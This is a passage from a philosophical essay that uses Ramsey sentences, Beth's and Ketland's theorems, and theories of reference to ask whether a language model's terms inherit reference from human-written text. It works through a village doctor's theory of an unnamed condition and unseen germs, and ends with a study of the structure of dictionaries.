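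The word "jackrabbit" in "blue-tailed jackrabbit" still refers to jackrabbits, which is why we can say that there are no blue-tailed ones. So the third premise still holds. But the relations between the words no longer reflect what jackrabbits are like, and the fourth premise relies on those relations to determine what other terms refer to. Model-written text can therefore keep its anchored words but lose much of its value as a theory. It can also make a claim look better supported than it is, since a thousand generated articles about Peano may all depend on the one that Luke read.

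In the long run, what a name refers to might change. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island by mistake. He proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. On this view, if models attached Gödel's life and work to the name "Peano" in enough articles, and people and later models learned the name from those articles, "Peano" might eventually refer to Gödel. This would take more than a few errors, and people who still used the name correctly would keep it referring to Peano. The anchor therefore depends on people continuing to use words for things they deal with, as well as on their past use.

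## What the anchored words settle about other terms and what they leave open

Suppose that the anchored words in a corpus refer, and that a model's words inherit their reference. The proposal's fourth premise is that the relations in the model's theory then determine what the remaining terms refer to, or at least narrow the candidates to a few. Logicians have exact results about when this happens, and it is much more likely for some terms than for others.

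### Three patients and a new word

The village doctor now has three patients. Ann and Ben are feverish, Cal is not, and only Ann is spotted. The doctor suspects that some of them have a condition that nobody has named, calls it T, and makes two claims about it:

1. Everyone who is spotted has T.
2. Only people who are feverish have T.

"Feverish" and "spotted" are anchored words, and T is not. The extension of T is the set of people who have it. Each patient either has T or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible extensions. The table shows which extensions fit the two claims, and which fit a third claim the doctor might add, that everyone who is feverish has T.

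| Who has T | 1. All the spotted | 2. Only the feverish | 3. All the feverish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no | yes | no |
| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Cal | no | no | no |
| Ann and Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann and Cal | yes | no | no |
| Ben and Cal | no | no | no |
| All three | yes | no | yes |

Claims 1 and 2 rule out six of the eight possible extensions of T. Ann must have T and Cal can't, but Ben may or may not have it. Adding claim 3 leaves only one extension, which consists of Ann and Ben.

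The number of candidates left by the first two claims depends on how many people, like Ben, are feverish but not spotted. In a village with 100 patients, 40 of them feverish and 10 of those spotted, 30 are feverish but not spotted, so T has 2³⁰ possible extensions, which is more than a billion. Even when anchored words set both a lower and an upper limit on a new term, they may leave many possible extensions between the two.

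The Ramsey sentence of claims 1 and 2 is that there is a set X that includes everyone who is spotted and nobody who isn't feverish. Such a set exists exactly when everyone spotted is feverish, so the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to that condition. Surprisingly, the third claim adds nothing to what the Ramsey sentence implies about the village, even though it reduces the candidates for T from two to one. If everyone spotted is feverish, the set of feverish people satisfies all three claims, and if someone is spotted but not feverish, no set satisfies even the first two. So how precisely a theory fixes a term is a separate matter from how much its Ramsey sentence implies about the world.

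### Beth's theorem

Claims 2 and 3 together give a definition, that someone has T if and only if they are feverish. The logician Evert Beth showed that a definition must turn up whenever a theory of a certain kind leaves a term no freedom. Van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, describes the theorem as the equivalence of two notions:

- A theory *implicitly defines* a term if fixing which things there are, and what all the other terms apply to, always fixes what that term applies to as well.
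- A theory *explicitly defines* a term if it implies a sentence of the form "x has T if and only if …", with only the other terms in the gap.

Beth's theorem is that a first-order theory implicitly defines a term if and only if it explicitly defines the term. A first-order theory applies "every" and "some" only to things, not to properties or relations.

An explicit definition of a term fixes what it applies to once we know what the other terms apply to. We can therefore prove that a theory does not define a term by finding two situations in which the theory is true and which differ only in what that term applies to. Van Benthem calls this Padoa's method. With claims 1 and 2 alone, T could apply only to Ann or to both Ann and Ben, so no definition of T follows from those claims.

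The other direction is harder. The usual argument relies on a theorem by William Craig. If one first-order statement implies another, then the first also implies some statement that uses only their shared vocabulary and that itself implies the second.

1. Write the theory out twice, once with T and once with a new word, T′, in its place.
2. If the theory implicitly defines T, the two copies together imply that whoever has T has T′.
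3. So the first copy, together with "x has T", implies "If the second copy is true, x has T′".
4. These two statements share only the O-terms. By Craig's theorem, there is a condition δ(x), stated in O-terms, that lies between them.
5. T′ is only T under another name. The theory therefore implies both that whoever has T meets the condition δ and that whoever meets it has T, so δ defines T.

With all three of the doctor's claims, δ(x) is "x is feverish".

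Implicit definition requires the theory to fix the term in every situation in which the theory is true. If Ben had been spotted too, the spotted people would have been the same as the feverish people, and claims 1 and 2 would have left only one extension for T. But those claims would still not have defined T, because they would have left its extension open in another village. On Lewis's account, a T-term names the only realizer that its theory actually has, so a coincidence like this is enough. Such coincidences could help the proposal about text, because a corpus records many particular facts as well as general claims. If the doctor adds the facts about all three patients to the theory, the enlarged theory does define T.

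*Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives a small theory that defines all its new terms. In this theory, nothing is both red and blue, all and only red things consist of "scarlatineal particles", and all and only blue things consist of "azurean particles". Once we know what is red and what is blue, we know where all the particles are, so we lose nothing by replacing the two new terms with variables. But this theory is unusual. In real physics, detectors are imperfect, so two different particle collisions can set off the same pattern of detectors, and the readings don't determine what happened. Van Benthem agrees that observable facts seldom fix a theoretical term uniquely, except where scientists have introduced the term as a convenient abbreviation.

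The same paper presents this as a dilemma for philosophers who think that a Ramsey sentence contains everything we can know from a theory. Either the O-terms define the new terms, which are then only shorthand, or the Ramsey sentence doesn't distinguish between situations that differ only in the new terms. The proposal about text faces a milder form of the dilemma. If anchored words completely fix a term in every situation the theory allows, a first-order theory could have done without that term. This is less of a drawback for a language model than for a physicist, since even a shorthand for something people can already describe may be worth finding if they had never noticed it.

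### When a Ramsey sentence is true

The doctor's Ramsey sentence turned out to be a claim about spots and fever. In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that something similar is true in general. They extended Newman's argument, which concerned claims about structure alone, to theories that keep their O-terms. They argued that if such a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows by logic or set theory, provided the right number of things exist. Two theories with the same true observational consequences would then both have true Ramsey sentences, whatever else they claimed.

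Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, makes this precise. He divides things into observed and unobserved. Observational predicates apply only to observed things, theoretical predicates only to unobserved things, and mixed predicates relate the two. He replaces the theoretical and mixed predicates with variables. The resulting Ramsey sentence can still refer to unobserved things in general, as in "there are at least three unobserved things", but it has no predicates left to describe them.

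The theorem is about what logicians call a model of a theory, which has nothing to do with language models. A logical model is any collection of things, together with an extension for each predicate, in which the theory is true. The things may be numbers, spoons or anything else. Ketland's theorem involves three conditions:

- A logical model is *full* if the variables for properties and relations range over every set of its things and every relation among them, within the division into observed and unobserved.
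- It is *empirically correct* if we can pair its observed things one to one with the real observed things, so that each O-term applies to things in the logical model exactly when it applies to their real partners.
- It has *the right number of unobserved things* if we can also pair its unobserved things one to one with the real ones.

A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full logical model that is empirically correct and has the right number of unobserved things.

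To prove this from left to right, suppose the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some relations among the real things make the theory true when assigned to the variables. The real things, with the O-terms as they are and these relations added, form a full logical model of the theory. This model meets the other two conditions because we can pair everything with itself.

To prove the right-to-left direction, suppose the theory has a logical model of the required kind. We pair the things in the model with the real things. For every relation S in the model, let S* hold between real things exactly when S holds between their partners. The real things with these new relations have the same structure as the model, and the O-terms already matched, so the theory is true of the real things too. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, because it requires only that some relations make the theory true.

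The second half is Newman's construction with the O-terms held fixed. It depends on fullness, because the variables must range over S* even if S* is only a list of pairs with nothing else in common. Anyone who limits the variables to natural properties can reject this step.

T doesn't fit Ketland's division, because it is an unanchored property of people whom the doctor can observe. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (Ketland, 2009) covers such cases with a version that has only one kind of thing. In that version, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a full logical model that matches all the real things, both in number and in what the O-terms apply to. Claims 1 and 2 have two logical models built on the actual patients, one for each extension that the table left open for T.

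The wording of 1985 was slightly too strong, because true observational consequences are not quite enough to make a theory's Ramsey sentence true. Van Benthem gives an example. Imagine an endless queue of patients, in which we can reach anyone by counting from the front. The only O-term is "is behind". A theory contains every true first-order sentence about the queue in these terms, and adds that the first patient doesn't have T, that if one patient doesn't have T then the next doesn't either, and that somebody does have T. In the real queue, the first two additions imply that nobody has T, which contradicts the third, so the Ramsey sentence is false. Yet the theory has no false first-order consequence about who is behind whom, because first-order sentences about the order can't rule out a longer queue with extra patients behind everyone we could reach by counting, and those extra patients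 could have T.

This is why Ketland requires a logical model that matches the observed things themselves. He proved that, in the version with one kind of thing, the difference disappears when there are finitely many things, so it can't affect a theory about three patients.

### Three germs

Suppose there are also exactly three germs, which nobody has seen. The doctor introduces a relation R and claims that it puts the germs in a strict order, with a first, a second and a third. There are 2⁹ = 512 relations among three things, and 6 of them are strict orders, one for each way of lining up the germs. All 6 fit the claim, and the anchored words give no basis for choosing among them. The Ramsey sentence, that some relation puts the germs in a strict order, is true of any three things.

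The doctor then adds that each germ infects exactly one patient and that no two germs infect the same patient. (Cal carries a germ but is not feverish.) Finally, the doctor claims that Ann's germ comes before Ben's in the order, and Ben's before Cal's.

"Infects" is a mixed predicate because it relates unseen germs to patients. If it is anchored, then which germ infects which patient is already settled, and only one order fits. We can even define R by saying that one germ bears R to another if and only if either the first infects Ann and the second infects Ben or Cal, or the first infects Ben and the second infects Cal.

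Now let "infects" be a variable as well. There are 6 ways to assign the three germs to the three patients, and exactly one order fits each assignment, so 6 pairs of relations fit the theory. Each of the 6 orders occurs in one of these pairs. Any germ can come first if the variable for "infects" connects it to Ann.

| What the doctor claims | "Infects" | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| R puts the germs in a strict order | not used | 6 orders |
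| Also, each germ infects a different patient, and the order is Ann's, Ben's, Cal's | anchored | 1 order |
| The same | variable | 6 pairs of relations, covering all 6 orders |

The last claim, about whose germ comes first, constrains the two relations even when both are variables. Without it, any of the 6 assignments could go with any of the 6 orders, which makes 36 pairs. The claim reduces these to 6 by tying the relations to each other, but it doesn't determine either one, because they can change together.

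We can use Ketland's theorem to check this without looking for any real relations in the village. Let the numbers 10, 20 and 30 stand for Ann, Ben and Cal, with "feverish" applying to 10 and 20 and "spotted" to 10. Let 1, 2 and 3 stand for the germs. Let "infects" connect 1 with 10, 2 with 20 and 3 with 30, and let R be "is less than". The doctor's claims about germs are all true of these numbers. The numbers also match the patients' symptoms and include three unobserved things, as the village does. So the Ramsey sentence is true of the village, and the only fact we used about the real germs is that there are three.

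### What an anchored "infects" leaves out

The philosopher Pierre Cruse objected in 2005 that mixed predicates should count as observational, so Ketland should not have replaced them with variables. Ketland answered with a version of the theorem in which the mixed predicates stay fixed, and the logical model has to match them as well as the O-terms. He thinks keeping them fixed achieves little, because what the theory claims about purely theoretical relations among unobserved things still reduces to a claim about how many such things there are.

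For example, suppose the doctor meant "is older than" by R, but nobody else understands R that way and the theory doesn't mention age. Suppose also that Cal's germ is the oldest. The doctor is then wrong about the germs, but the Ramsey sentence with "infects" anchored is still true, because there is a relation that orders the germs as the doctor said, namely the one we defined through their patients. The sentence implies that each germ infects a different patient, which could have been false, but it implies nothing about age.

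Ketland is right that this is a poor result for someone who wants the Ramsey sentence to capture what the doctor believes about germs. It is a better result for the fourth premise, because anchoring a single mixed predicate reduced the candidates for R from 6 to 1. But the remaining candidate may not be the relation the doctor had in mind.

If the doctor writes "is older than" in its ordinary sense, the problem doesn't arise. People already understand the phrase from its use for trees and grandparents, so we don't need to replace it with a variable, and the claim that Ann's germ is older than Cal's is false. Many ordinary words apply to both seen and unseen things. Ketland's example is "part of". A thumb is part of a hand, a blood cell is part of a thumb, and a molecule is part of a blood cell. His theorem needs a separate predicate for each of these cases, and only the first is observational.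 He admits that the division is artificial. According to *Ramsey equivalence*, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi have argued that a defender of Ramsey sentences may keep all such words, including "has mass", and replace only the predicates that apply to nothing observable.

This is the most favourable case for the proposal, since a theory can then include substantial claims about unseen things. But a corpus has to supply such words with their ordinary meaning intact, and the same dilemma still applies to any terms that remain variables.

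Melia and Saatsi also considered letting the variables range only over qualitative properties, which depend on what things are like and not on which things they are. One way to make this precise is to allow only relations that we can define without naming individual things. Under this limit, the Ramsey sentence about the germs is false when "infects" is a variable, because nothing in the anchored vocabulary distinguishes one germ from another and so no order among them is definable. If "infects" is anchored instead, we can describe each germ by its patient and define any relation among the germs, so the limit excludes nothing. The Ramsey sentence still leaves out the doctor's private relation of age.

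### What this means for a language model

For a language model, the counterparts of T are terms with many direct connections to anchored words. Suppose a model's theory includes claims about which spotted, feverish or recently bitten people have some unnamed condition. Each claim can settle whether a particular person has it, and with enough claims few candidates may remain. More text can help if it contains the right kind of claim, but a million more sentences about Ann's spots would not settle whether Ben has T.

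The counterparts of R are terms that the theory connects mainly to each other. More text may not help here, because a longer list of connections among unanchored terms still has as many interpretations as there are ways to swap the unobserved things. A strict order of ten germs has 10! = 3,628,800 possible interpretations. A language model could hold an elaborate and consistent set of such claims, but all we could learn from them about the unobserved things themselves is roughly how many there are. Ketland credits Roy Cook with the remark that turning theoretical terms into variables "reduces physics to counting".

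A claim about how many things there are isn't always trivial. Russell pointed out in his 1928 letter to Newman, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote, that such a claim is more informative if the number is finite. A doctor would want to know whether an outbreak involves three kinds of germ or three hundred. But the doctor would also want to know which kinds make people ill, and for that the theory needs "makes ill" or another anchored word that relates the germs to the patients.

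Demopoulos and Friedman also read Newman's argument as an argument about how theoretical terms get their reference. On Russell's view, as they reconstruct it, a term's connection with observation and its place in a structure together fix what it refers to. We learn from the connection with observation which things the theory is about, germs and not numbers, for example. But by Newman's argument, structure can't then pick out the term's reference among those things. In the example, knowing that R relates germs leaves all 6 orders possible.

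They conclude that neither Russell nor the later empiricists gave a correct account of theoretical reference, and they doubt that any account can succeed unless it starts from the language of physics. Russell could hardly accept that advice, since he wanted to explain how physical terms get their meaning. Most of it is compatible with the proposal about text, because a corpus already contains the language of physics. If a model inherits the reference of terms like "electron" from physicists, structure has to fix reference only for terms that humans have never used.

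Even a single remaining extension may not identify a property. T applies to Ann and Ben, but they may also be the only patients who drank from the mill well. "Is feverish" and "drank from the mill well" would then have the same extension and count as the same candidate in the theorems. The doctor could separate them by finding someone who is feverish but never drank there. A theory that covers many villages is more likely to include such a person than one that covers three patients, so a broad corpus has an advantage that counting the extensions in a single village doesn't show.

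### From exact sentences to graded predictions

All of this assumes sentences that are simply true or false. A language model produces probabilities, but the negative part of the result carries over with little change. Suppose a model is 90% confident that there are exactly three germs, each with its own patient, but only 15% confident that their ages run in the order Ann's, Ben's, Cal's. If "infects" and R are both variables, the Ramsey sentence is true whenever there are three germs, so the model should be at least 90% confident of it despite its doubt about the ages. More generally, if we swap the germs around and carry all their unanchored relations along, the model's confidence in any general claim about them stays the same. Using probabilities therefore gives us no reason to prefer one germ's place in the order to another's.

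When anchored words narrow down a term's possible extensions, we can rank the remaining candidates by probability. Suppose a model is certain of claims 1 and 2 and 90% confident of claim 3, that everyone feverish has T. Given the symptoms of these three patients, claim 3 is true exactly when Ben has T. So the extension with Ann and Ben has a probability of 90%, and the extension with Ann alone has 10%.

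Beth's theorem also has a graded version. In continuous logic, a predicate takes a value between 0 and 1, so a patient might be feverish to degree 0.7. *Modular functionals and perturbations of Nakano spaces* (2008) proves that, in this logic, a predicate whose value is always fixed by the other terms must have a definition in those terms. The definition may be a limit of formulas, meaning that for any margin of error, some formula in the O-terms gives T's value to within that margin, but perhaps no formula gives it exactly. *The model theory of metric lattices* (2025) remarks that the theorem is even more useful here than in ordinary logic, because such limits are hard to find directly. The proof also implies that small enough differences in the values of the O-terms can make only a small difference to T.

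This doesn't yet cover language models. A value of 0.7 for "feverish" describes how feverish someone is, whereas a model's 0.7 is at best its confidence that they are feverish. The theorem also requires the O-terms to fix T exactly in every situation the theory allows. A model's theory will usually fix a term only for the most part, or with high probability. Van Benthem asks whether softer versions of Beth's theorem could supply definitions with exceptions, and leaves the question open.

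Such a version may be hard to obtain. Under the diversity condition, the internal states of two language models whose predictions match exactly differ only by a linear transformation, but Nielsen and colleagues showed that models whose predictions nearly match can have quite different internal states. A result that holds for exact matches may therefore not hold even approximately for near ones.

The exact result understates, in one respect, what a graded theory contains. A Ramsey sentence can lose the support that one observation gives to another, as the earlier example of the fever and the rash showed. Israel Scheffler argued for this with two theories. In an example of this kind, one doctor holds that everyone with T is feverish and spotted, and another that everyone with T is feverish and not spotted. On seeing a fever, the first may expect spots and the second clear skin. But the Ramsey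 sentences of the two theories can't support opposite expectations, because both are true whatever happens and are therefore logically equivalent.

Critics replied that the doctors infer T from the fever and then the spots from T, which relies on two rules of evidence that together would let any statement support any other. As Raatikainen recounts, Ilkka Niiniluoto repaired the argument in 1972 by treating the inference as a single step, from the theory and the fever to the spots. The repaired argument needs only the principle that if a theory and some evidence support a conclusion, a logically equivalent theory and the same evidence don't support the opposite conclusion.

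A language model that predicts spots after a fever keeps this kind of support in its probabilities, even where a Ramsey sentence would lose it. But the support it keeps is a relation between spots and fever, which we can state in anchored words without mentioning T. R has no such restatement when "infects" is unanchored, because any observation of the patients is equally likely under every order of the germs.

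## Scientific words whose reference people have already fixed

The village doctor had to describe germs using words for symptoms. A language model has a much larger vocabulary to build on, because its corpus already contains "germ", "electron", "gene" and "inflation". People introduced each of these words, or a new sense of it, along with a theory. But Lewis's O-terms only have to be older than the theory in question, so a T-term of physics can be an O-term for whatever a model adds to physics.

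### "Electron" in both roles

George Stoney coined "electron" in 1891 to name the basic unit of electric charge. Six years later, J. J. Thomson studied cathode rays, which make the glass glow at one end of an evacuated tube. He found that electric and magnetic fields bend the rays as they would bend a stream of very light, negatively charged particles, and physicists came to call these particles electrons. At that point the word was a T-term. Its theory was roughly that there is a kind of particle that carries one unit of negative charge, makes up cathode rays and is part of every atom.

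The O-terms of this theory included "glow" and "magnet", but also "atom", which is hardly an observation term. Papineau argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) that "atom" can help define "electron" without circularity, because we can explain what atoms are without mentioning what is inside them.

By 1930 "electron" had become an O-term in a new theory. Some nuclei emit an electron as they decay, and physicists had found that energy seemed to go missing when this happened. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now known as the neutrino, carries away the missing energy. Physicists could identify the neutrino only by description until they detected one in 1956.

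A language model might use "electron" as Pauli did. Suppose a model that predicts text about batteries comes to track an unnamed quantity that depends on how electrons move between two materials. The Ramsey sentence for this addition needs a variable only for the new quantity and can keep the word "electron", because people settled its use long before the model existed.

### Whether Newman's objection goes away

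The philosopher Neil Dewar points out in *Ramsey equivalence* that Newman's objection applies to exactly those words that we replace with variables. So if a model's theory keeps "electron" and "gene", the objection affects only the theory's new terms.

But the same question arises for people. If physicists had fixed the reference of "electron" only through a Ramsey sentence whose O-terms all describe visible things, many assignments of unseen things would fit their theory, just as six orders of the germs fitted the doctor's. A model that gets its reference from physicists can't get a more definite one than they had. If human use left six candidates for "electron", a new term that the model defines using "electron" could also have six.

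A new term defined using an indeterminate word may have fewer possible referents than the word itself. For example, relativity revealed two quantities that fit much of what Newtonian physicists said about "mass". Rest mass is the same at any speed, while relativistic mass grows as a body moves faster. A term defined as "the mass of a body that is standing still" has the same value on both readings. "Mass times speed" has two values, which differ by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner. For a particle at 80% of the speed of light, the relativistic value is 1.67 times the other. How much harm the old word's indeterminacy does, if any, therefore depends on how the new term is defined and what it is applied to.

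How much indeterminacy a model inherits therefore depends on how people fix the reference of scientific words. They might fix it through causal contact with things or through descriptions, or they might never fix it completely.

### Causal contact through instruments

On the causal account, Thomson could have introduced a word for "whatever is making that spot glow" while knowing almost nothing else about it. The word would still refer to the same thing after physicists changed their minds about what it was like, so a model trained on texts from 1900 and 2020 can inherit a single reference. This also answers Newman's objection, because even if a collection of numbers has the same structure as the particles in the tube, the word doesn't refer to the numbers, since they don't cause the glow.

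Still, "whatever is making that spot glow" could refer to several things, since the voltage across the tube and the person who switched it on also help to cause the glow. Leitgeb (2022), in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, notes that such phrases leave open how far back along the causal chain to go and what type of causation counts. Pointing is no more definite, since anyone who points at water also points at oxygen.

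Papineau has two other objections. One is that the causal account gives referents to words that intuitively have none. "Phlogiston" would refer to de-oxygenated gas and "spirit possession" to a psychological disturbance, because those were present when people applied the words. The other is that physicists introduced words like "neutrino" and "quark" for hypothetical particles before any experiment had revealed them, so there was no sample to name.

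The second objection matters more here, since a model may also infer something before anyone has detected it. But causal contact doesn't have to fix the reference of every scientific word. If it fixes what "electron" refers to, a description that uses "electron" may be enough to fix what "neutrino" refers to.

### Descriptions with blurred edges

On Lewis's account, "electron" refers to the only thing that fits the theory of electrons. Deciding which claims about electrons belong to this theory is hard, because scientists rarely say which of their claims are definitions and which are discoveries. Several things will fit the theory if we include too few claims, and nothing will fit if we include so many that one is false.

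Papineau thinks we usually don't need to decide exactly which claims define a scientific word. He divides the accepted claims about a thing into those that definitely help to define the word, those that definitely don't, and those whose status is unclear. If only one thing fits the claims in the first group, and it also fits the unclear ones, then the word refers to that thing regardless of which unclear claims we count as part of the definition.

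| Word | Definitely part of the definition | Unclear | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | The smallest part of matter that chemistry can separate, with a different kind for each element, combining in simple whole-number ratios | Has a nucleus | The same things, with or without the unclear claim |
| Gene | The undisputed criteria, which several kinds of stretches of DNA meet | Further criteria that would narrow them down | Not settled |
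| Straight line | The shortest path between two points | Obeys Euclid's geometry, which nothing in physical space does exactly | Either shortest paths or nothing |

In cases like the last two, people have to choose whether to keep the word. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, and that electricity was a fluid too. When both theories turned out to be wrong, they kept the word "electricity" and stopped using "caloric". Papineau finds no principle behind this difference. He suspects it depends on whether the scientists who revised a theory wanted to appear to continue a tradition or break with it.

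His account also explains how millions of writers can share a reference without sharing a definition. A chemist and an electrician may disagree about which claims define "electron". They still refer to the same thing if, for each of them, that thing is the only one that fits the claims they definitely include in the definition, and it also fits the claims they might include.

How often a claim occurs in a corpus doesn't show how much it contributes to a definition. Schoolbooks often compare electrons to planets going round the sun, but when physicists gave up that picture, they didn't conclude that there were no electrons. Papineau suggests asking speakers what they would say if a claim turned out to be false. They might say that the thing doesn't exist, that they had been wrong about it, or that they aren't sure. A corpus contains real answers because it includes what scientists wrote after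 a theory failed. A model could learn from those passages which claims people were willing to give up.

All of this depends on two assumptions Papineau makes in his notes. He limits the candidates to natural properties, which excludes arbitrary collections like Newman's lists of pairs. He also requires the O-terms to include words for physical links, such as "causes", "physically necessitates" and "is probabilistically correlated with". If they included only words like "red", "square" and "adjacent to", unintended interpretations would always fit.

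### Accepting more than one candidate

Leitgeb considers what follows if human use never fixes a single interpretation of a word. Facts about how people use a language and about the world rule out most interpretations of it. He calls the remaining ones "admissible", and there may be one or many. For Newton's "mass" he follows the philosopher Hartry Field, who argued that rest mass and relativistic mass each make some but not all of Newton's central claims true, and that nothing settles which one Newton meant.

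Leitgeb then treats "the intended interpretation" as a T-term and replaces it with a variable. He claims only that some admissible interpretation exists and that a sentence is true if and only if it is true on that interpretation. Every sentence is then either true or false, as in ordinary logic, but the facts don't always determine which. We can conclude that Newton's "mass" refers to either rest mass or relativistic mass, but not which one.

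On this account, a model would inherit all the admissible interpretations of a word. This would make no difference for most purposes, because both readings of "mass" give practically the same result for bricks and lorries. Later usage can also reduce the number of interpretations. Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass, a change that Leitgeb would call a specification. But when a model continues a text that uses the word as Newton did, further training will not settle which reading is correct, because Newton's usage left that open.

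"Inflation" is a similar case. Cosmologists use the word for a rapid expansion of the early universe, and economists use it for a general rise in prices. Different price indices can give different rates for the same year. A sentence about hyperinflation will usually be true on any reasonable index, but "inflation rose slightly in March" may be true on some and false on others.

The theory does not guarantee that the admissible interpretations are few or similar. This may not matter in arithmetic. If arithmetic is only about structure, infinitely many interpretations of the number words are admissible, and mathematicians lose nothing. It would matter a great deal for "electron", because we don't want that word to refer to just anything with the right structure. Whether it can avoid referring that way depends on causal contact or description, and both accounts rely on the word "causes".

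### Keeping "causes" and "it is a law that"

The best-developed arguments about such words come from the debate over structural realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that many philosophers consider it the most defensible form of scientific realism. Frigg and Votsis describe structural realists as accepting what a theory implies about observable things, but only its structural claims about unobservable ones. Many structural realists express those claims with a Ramsey sentence, so they need to answer Newman's objection.

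*Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (Cruse, 2005) and *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (Melia and Saatsi, 2006) reply that structural realists can leave mixed predicates such as "causes" and "part of" in the Ramsey sentence.

An example from Frigg and Votsis shows why this helps. The theory is that if something is a radium atom and decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks. If we replace "is a radium atom" and "decays" with variables, the claim becomes that there are two properties and that a click occurs whenever something has both. This is true even if there is no radium, because we can choose two properties that nothing has together. If we then add that a change in some unseen part of the sample causes each click, and don't replace "part of" and "causes" with variables, the new Ramsey sentence makes a real claim about unseen things, because it could be false,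 for instance if stray radiation from elsewhere caused some of the clicks.

Melia and Saatsi accept that this isn't enough, because some theories would still constrain the unobservable world too little. They recommend adding words for how properties depend on each other, such as "it is physically necessary that", which logicians can write as □. The Ramsey sentence ∃X Θ(O, X) then becomes ∃X □Θ(O, X), which means that there is some property X of which the theory is true in every physically possible situation. This seems to exclude Newman's lists. A list of the atoms that decayed may match the actual clicks, but it doesn't cover the atoms that might have decayed instead.

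Dewar shows that a cleverer list still works:

1. Suppose that, for every physically possible situation, the theory has a logical model that matches the situation in what the O-terms apply to and in how many things there are.
2. In each situation, use Newman's method to choose a set of things for X to apply to, so that the theory comes out true.
3. Let X be the property that applies to the chosen set in each situation. The sets need have nothing in common.
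4. The theory is then true of X in every physically possible situation, so the modal Ramsey sentence is true.

The modal word requires the theory to fit what we could have observed as well as what we did observe, but it still doesn't specify what the unobserved things are like. Dewar's result generalises observations by Zanja Yudell, who argued in 2010 that the modal remedy works only if the variables range over natural properties. Melia and Saatsi had rejected that restriction, partly because properties that scientists take to be fundamental sometimes turn out to be mixtures of several others.

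Dewar also tries combining the modal word with a limited range of properties that includes any we can define from others in the range. This rules out the stitched-together lists, but some content still disappears. "Every Q is an R" becomes "There are two properties such that, necessarily, everything with one has the other", which is true because we can choose the same property twice. He doubts that any further adjustment will help.

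He is arguing against the idea that some version of the Ramsey sentence captures all the structural content of a theory. The proposal about text requires only that the words we keep narrow down what the words we replace could refer to. "Every Q is an R" keeps only logical words, so it can't identify what Q and R refer to. The radium theory is a better guide because it also keeps "causes" and "part of", which narrow the candidates.

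### From visible causes to invisible ones

These words can help only if people's use of them determines how they apply to electrons and atoms as well as to hammers and nails. Grover Maxwell gave some reason to think it does when he argued in 1962 that looking through a window, through spectacles and through a microscope form a continuous series, with no sharp line between what we observe and what we infer. If so, it would be odd for "part of" to change its meaning partway along the series. A corpus contains uses of the phrase at every stage, from the parts of a bicycle to the parts of a nucleus.

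A sceptic can still invent a relation that matches causation among visible things but links arbitrarily chosen pairs of invisible ones. All our sentences about hammers fit both relations equally well, and the sceptic can make the sentences about electrons fit too by rearranging what the other words refer to, as Putnam did. Lewis answers that some candidate meanings are more natural than others, and Sud reports in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that many philosophers now accept this view. Causation is more natural than the invented relation, so "causes" refers to causation.

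However, *Accept no substitutes* (Sider 2025) treats naturalness as an undefined posit, and the word "natural" as getting its reference from its role in theorising, much as a theoretical predicate in physics does. "Natural" would then be another T-term, and we would be using it to explain how the other T-terms refer. Lewis can adapt the causal theorists' reply to Putnam and say that naturalness itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

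Even if Lewis is right, some ordinary words change meaning when physicists apply them to very small things. Melia and Saatsi's examples of words to keep include "is located in region r" and "has velocity v". A train has both a location and a velocity at the same time, but in quantum mechanics an electron can't have exact values of both. An electron's "spin" is not the turning of a tiny ball. Dewar mentions "colour charge red", a property of quarks that has nothing to do with the colour of litmus paper. Physicists explained these new senses in print, so a model can learn the difference from text, but a familiar word won't always have its familiar meaning.

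The phrase "it is a law that" may help least in fixing what words like "electron" refer to. Papineau remarks that anything that follows from true scientific theory is physically necessary. If the phrase meant only that, keeping it fixed would add little, because which theories are true depends partly on what those words refer to. If laws also determine what would happen in other circumstances, people have learned about them mainly by intervening, for example by switching off the voltage and seeing the glass stop glowing. That experiment is already evidence about what causes the glow, so "causes" probably does more than any word for laws to connect "electron" to electrons.

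## Experiments that place an unknown term by its relations to known words

Beth's theorem covers theories that fix a term exactly in every situation. For real words and language models, only experiments can show how many known terms it takes to place an unknown one and how often this succeeds.

### How many words a dictionary needs

The learner in Harnad's example, who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, would need to know some of the words already. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, calculated the smallest number of words a reader must already know to learn all the others from their definitions.

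They treated a dictionary as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from one word to another if the first occurs in the second's definition. They ignored small grammatical words such as "if" and "is". A reader can learn a word once they know all the remaining words in its definition.

| Word | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | cold |
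| cold | not hot | hot |
| ill | not well | well |
| well | not ill | ill |
| fever | being hot when ill | hot, ill |

We can find the smallest sufficient set in three steps.

1. Remove any word that no definition uses, and repeat until there are no more such words. Here only "fever" goes. The words that remain are the kernel, and a reader who knows them can learn the rest.
2. Find the loops, which are routes along the arrows that return to where they started. One loop joins "hot" and "cold", and the other joins "ill" and "well".
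3. Choose as few words as possible while including at least one from every loop. These loops have no word in common, so we need two words, such as "hot" and "ill".

Either word from each pair will do, so there are four smallest sets. A reader who knows "cold" and "well" can learn "hot" and "ill", and then "fever".

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that knowing at least one word in every loop of definitions is both necessary and sufficient for learning the rest from the dictionary. It is necessary because a reader who knows no word in a loop can't learn any of them, since each word's definition depends on another word in the loop. It is sufficient because the remaining unknown words then form no loop among themselves, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. The reader can learn that word and repeat the process.

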